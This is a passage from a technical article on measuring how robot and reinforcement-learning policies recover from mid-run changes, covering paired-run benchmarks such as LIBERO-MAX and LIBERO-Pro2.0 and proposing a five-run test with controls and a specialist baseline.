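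Averaging also delays the measured recovery. Suppose an agent succeeds in every episode before a change, fails in the first ten after it, and then succeeds in every episode again. The 50-episode average falls to 0.8 and doesn't return to 0.9 until the 55th episode after the change, when five of the failures have dropped out of the average. The measured recovery time is 55 episodes, although the agent needed only ten. Evaluators can avoid this delay by running many separate copies of the experiment and averaging across them at each episode.

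The 90% recovery target was also unfair to A2C and PPO, which succeeded only about 81% and 73% of the time even before the change. The average recovery time was exactly 90 episodes in three of the fifteen cases. This could mean that in each case three runs never recovered, and so counted as 150 episodes each, while the other two needed no recovery.

PPO was still improving when the program began to round its action scores. Its average success rose from 73% before the change to 81% after it, but it improved more in runs with no change, so rounding had held it back. The experiment didn't include copies of the agents with learning turned off at the change, so it doesn't show how much of each recovery came from learning.

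### Paired runs in LIBERO-MAX

Two runs of the same policy can diverge long before a change occurs, which makes the effect of the change harder to measure. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, dealt with this problem in a benchmark published in September. It uses simulated table-top tasks in which a robot arm has to pick up and place objects. Each test is a pair of runs:

1. Run the policy with no change and record its actions.
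2. Restore the starting state and replay the same actions until the gripper first comes close to a chosen object, usually the one it has to pick up.
3. Make one lasting change, such as moving the object, and let the policy continue from there.

The two runs in each pair are identical until the change. The benchmark has 8,000 pairs, with 1,000 for each of eight kinds of change: the target moves, its destination moves, the camera shifts, the images become noisy, the lighting changes, the colours change, five irrelevant objects appear, or an obstacle blocks the approach.

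Zhang and colleagues tested fourteen pretrained policies of the kind that RoboAda adapts, some of which had also learned to predict what happens next. Changes during the run lowered every policy's success rate, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The policies failed with a change in 20.8% to 56.1% of the episodes they solved without one.

Of the policies, SmolVLA had the smallest average loss but also the largest share of broken successes. Comparing it with MolmoAct2, which had the highest success rate, shows why.

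| Number of pairs, out of 8,000 | SmolVLA | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the change | 2,086 | 6,427 |
| Solved without the change but failed with it | 1,170 | 1,336 |
| Failed without the change but solved with it | 287 | 264 |
| Net loss | 883 (11.0 points) | 1,072 (13.4 points) |
| Share of successes broken | 56.1% | 20.8% |

SmolVLA's small average loss is a sign of low ability, not robustness. It solved only 26.1% of the tasks without a change, so its success rate could not have fallen by more than 26.1 points. The changes made it fail more than half of the tasks it had otherwise solved, but these were a small share of all 8,000 pairs. It also solved 287 tasks only with a change, which reduced the net loss further.

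The share of broken successes can mislead too. When the camera shifted, a policy called HiMem-WAM lost 66 successes and gained 67. The shift broke 9% of its successes, although its success rate hardly changed. Some of these may have been lucky successes that any small disturbance would have upset. Reporting all four possible outcomes, as Zhang and colleagues do, avoids choosing between the two measures.

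Pairing also reduces the number of runs needed. Judging by MolmoAct2's results, measuring the loss equally precisely with separate runs would take about twice as many.

Moving the target caused the largest loss for eleven of the fourteen policies. Sensor noise was worst for two others, one of which fell from a 43.4% success rate to 0.3%. Changes in lighting did little harm. Zhang and colleagues also counted runs that never came near enough to the object to trigger the change, so the average losses slightly understate the effect of changes that did occur.

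### Does it matter when the change comes?

Policies that fail after a camera shift may be unable to work from the new view. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran the same 1,000 camera cases with the shift present from the start.

| Policy | Success with no shift | Shift from the start | Shift during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

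All three policies did better when the view changed later in the run. They could approach the object from the familiar view, which left less to do from the unfamiliar one. A higher score after a change during the run therefore doesn't necessarily show adaptation. Most of the loss for X-VLA and π0.5 came from the new view itself, since they did even worse when they had it from the start.

In 84 cases, a policy succeeded both without a shift and with one from the start, but failed when the same shift came during the run. This may be because these policies plan several movements at a time and carry out some of them before taking a new observation. But in 13 of the 84 cases, the policy had no previously planned movements left to carry out, so outdated plans can't explain every failure.

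Observing more often did not prevent the loss. Zhang and colleagues varied how many movements four of the policies made between observations, and a change lowered success by at least 11.1 points at every setting. The smaller loss again came with a lower success rate. X-VLA lost the least when it observed after every two movements, but it then succeeded only 10.8% of the time with a change. When it observed after every 16 movements, it lost 21.1 points but succeeded 39.2% of the time.

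*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a related but larger benchmark from October, tests 17 policies on eight tasks with 22 static changes, which are present from the start, and 20 runtime changes, which begin during the run. The static changes lowered success by an average of 32.1 points and the runtime changes by 26.5. The two lists contain different faults, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that later changes are easier in general. Many of the runtime faults were also temporary, such as a brief loss of the camera image, while the static changes lasted for the whole run.

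More closely matched pairs point in opposite directions. The table gives the success rates of LingBot-VA, the policy that did best under runtime changes.

| Change | From the start | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| The destination moves or turns | 56.7% | 29.2% |
| The camera moves | 6.3% | 60.8% |

Moving the destination after the robot has picked up the object interrupts a plan already under way. When the camera moves late, as in *LIBERO-MAX*, the robot has less of the task left to do from the new view, and in some cases the camera may move only briefly. A test with the change present from the start would not have predicted the result in either case.

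### What the robot-arm tests can show about adaptation

Following a moved object doesn't require adaptation as defined here, because the object's new position is visible in the next image and a fixed policy can respond to it. Neither benchmark changes the physical properties that a policy would have to infer from its experience. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* explicitly leaves mass, friction and damping unchanged. A policy could do well on both benchmarks without being able to detect that its load had become heavier.

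*LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes an experiment that comes close to disabling adaptation. Starting just before the change, the policy received the same old image for about an eighth of the usual task length. When the target moved, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 5.4% of the time with fresh images and never with the frozen image. The difference is small, but the policy rarely succeeded even with fresh images. Without a change, freezing the image cut its success rate from 97.1% to 45.6%.

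Fresh images sometimes lowered the success rate. When an obstacle appeared on the arm's route, Cosmos Policy succeeded 9.0% of the time with fresh images and 50.0% with the frozen image. Seeing the obstacle apparently disrupted the policy more than the obstacle itself did. This experiment shows whether a policy makes good use of current images, but it doesn't isolate adaptation, because a fixed policy needs current images too. To measure adaptation, the evaluator has to keep supplying fresh images and stop the policy from using what it has learned since the change.

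In a further experiment with temporary faults, pausing the robot after the fault began raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies, most likely because the fault often ended during the pause. Waiting is a sensible response to a temporary fault, but recovering this way is weak evidence that a policy can cope with a lasting change.

Not all of these policies were trained with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues describe their fourteen policies as trained on demonstrations and other recorded data, and they don't mention reinforcement learning for any of them. A policy that imitates successful demonstrations may see few examples of mistakes and recoveries, whereas a reinforcement learning agent makes many mistakes in training. We therefore can't infer from the size of the losses how well robust or adaptive reinforcement learning would cope with the same events.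 The paired method would work equally well for testing reinforcement learning agents.

### A minimal test

An evaluator can separate robustness from adaptation by extending each pair of runs in *LIBERO-MAX* to five runs. All five start from the same physical state at the moment of the change. In the floor example, the robot has used the fast gait for 50 steps when the floor freezes, and the test lasts another 50 steps.

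| Run | Policy after the change | Floor | Points in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy under test | Switches gait after scoring 0 | Icy | 49 |
| Unchanged control | The same | Dry | 50 |
| Adaptation switched off | Keeps the fast gait | Icy | 0 |
| Fixed robust baseline | Shuffles | Icy | 30 |
| Specialist | Uses the ice gait from the first step | Icy | 50 |

The *unchanged control* shows how the policy would have done without the change. An agent that is still learning needs this control, as PPO's improvement in the grid world shows. If the evaluator adds a run on the unchanged floor with adaptation switched off, the control can also show whether adaptation does harm when nothing has changed, as it did for several of the methods compared with RoboAda.

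Switching adaptation off at the moment of the change shows how much adaptation contributed to the recovery. For a recurrent policy, this test requires the precautions described earlier for memory checks. In the floor example, adaptation adds 49 points. If the policy recovered equally well with adaptation off, the recovery would have come from ordinary feedback or from the end of a temporary fault.

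The *fixed robust baseline* shows whether adapting was better than being cautious from the start. The adaptive robot scored 19 points more than the shuffle on the ice, and it also scored more on the dry floor. For a fair comparison, the baseline should be trained on the same range of conditions and with the same amount of experience as the adaptive policy. It should also run from the beginning in a separate test, since a cautious policy might never have reached the position where the five runs start.

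The *specialist* knows the new dynamics, so its score shows what is still achievable after the change. In the example, the adaptive robot loses only one point from having to discover the ice. Without a specialist, an evaluator can't tell a poor policy from an impossible task. Zhang and colleagues used automatic checks to exclude many impossible cases, but had not finished a human review of whether the remaining tasks were feasible.

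*LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes a specialist made by training π0.5 further on a few types of change, with 80 demonstrations from other tasks. The training raised average success on the test tasks from 47.9% to 70.1%. With obstacles in the way, success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, so the original policy's failures there were not due to impossible tasks. With altered cameras, the specialist succeeded only 20.8% of the time, while Cosmos Policy reached 57.1%. A specialist's score is therefore only a lower bound on what is achievable, and comparing a policy with a badly trained specialist makes the policy look better than it is.

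Finally, the test has to leave *enough time to recover*. The adaptive robot needs three steps on the ice to overtake the shuffle, so a floor test that ended after two would favour the shuffle. Real robots can need far longer: Domberg and Schildbach's model car took about 10,000 steps to drive steadily after its move from the simulator, so a test of 5,000 steps would have recorded a failure. The evaluator should set the window before seeing the results, based on how quickly the method learns in trial runs, and publish the whole performance curve. If the curve is still rising when the window ends, the evaluator should state that the policy has not reached its final level.
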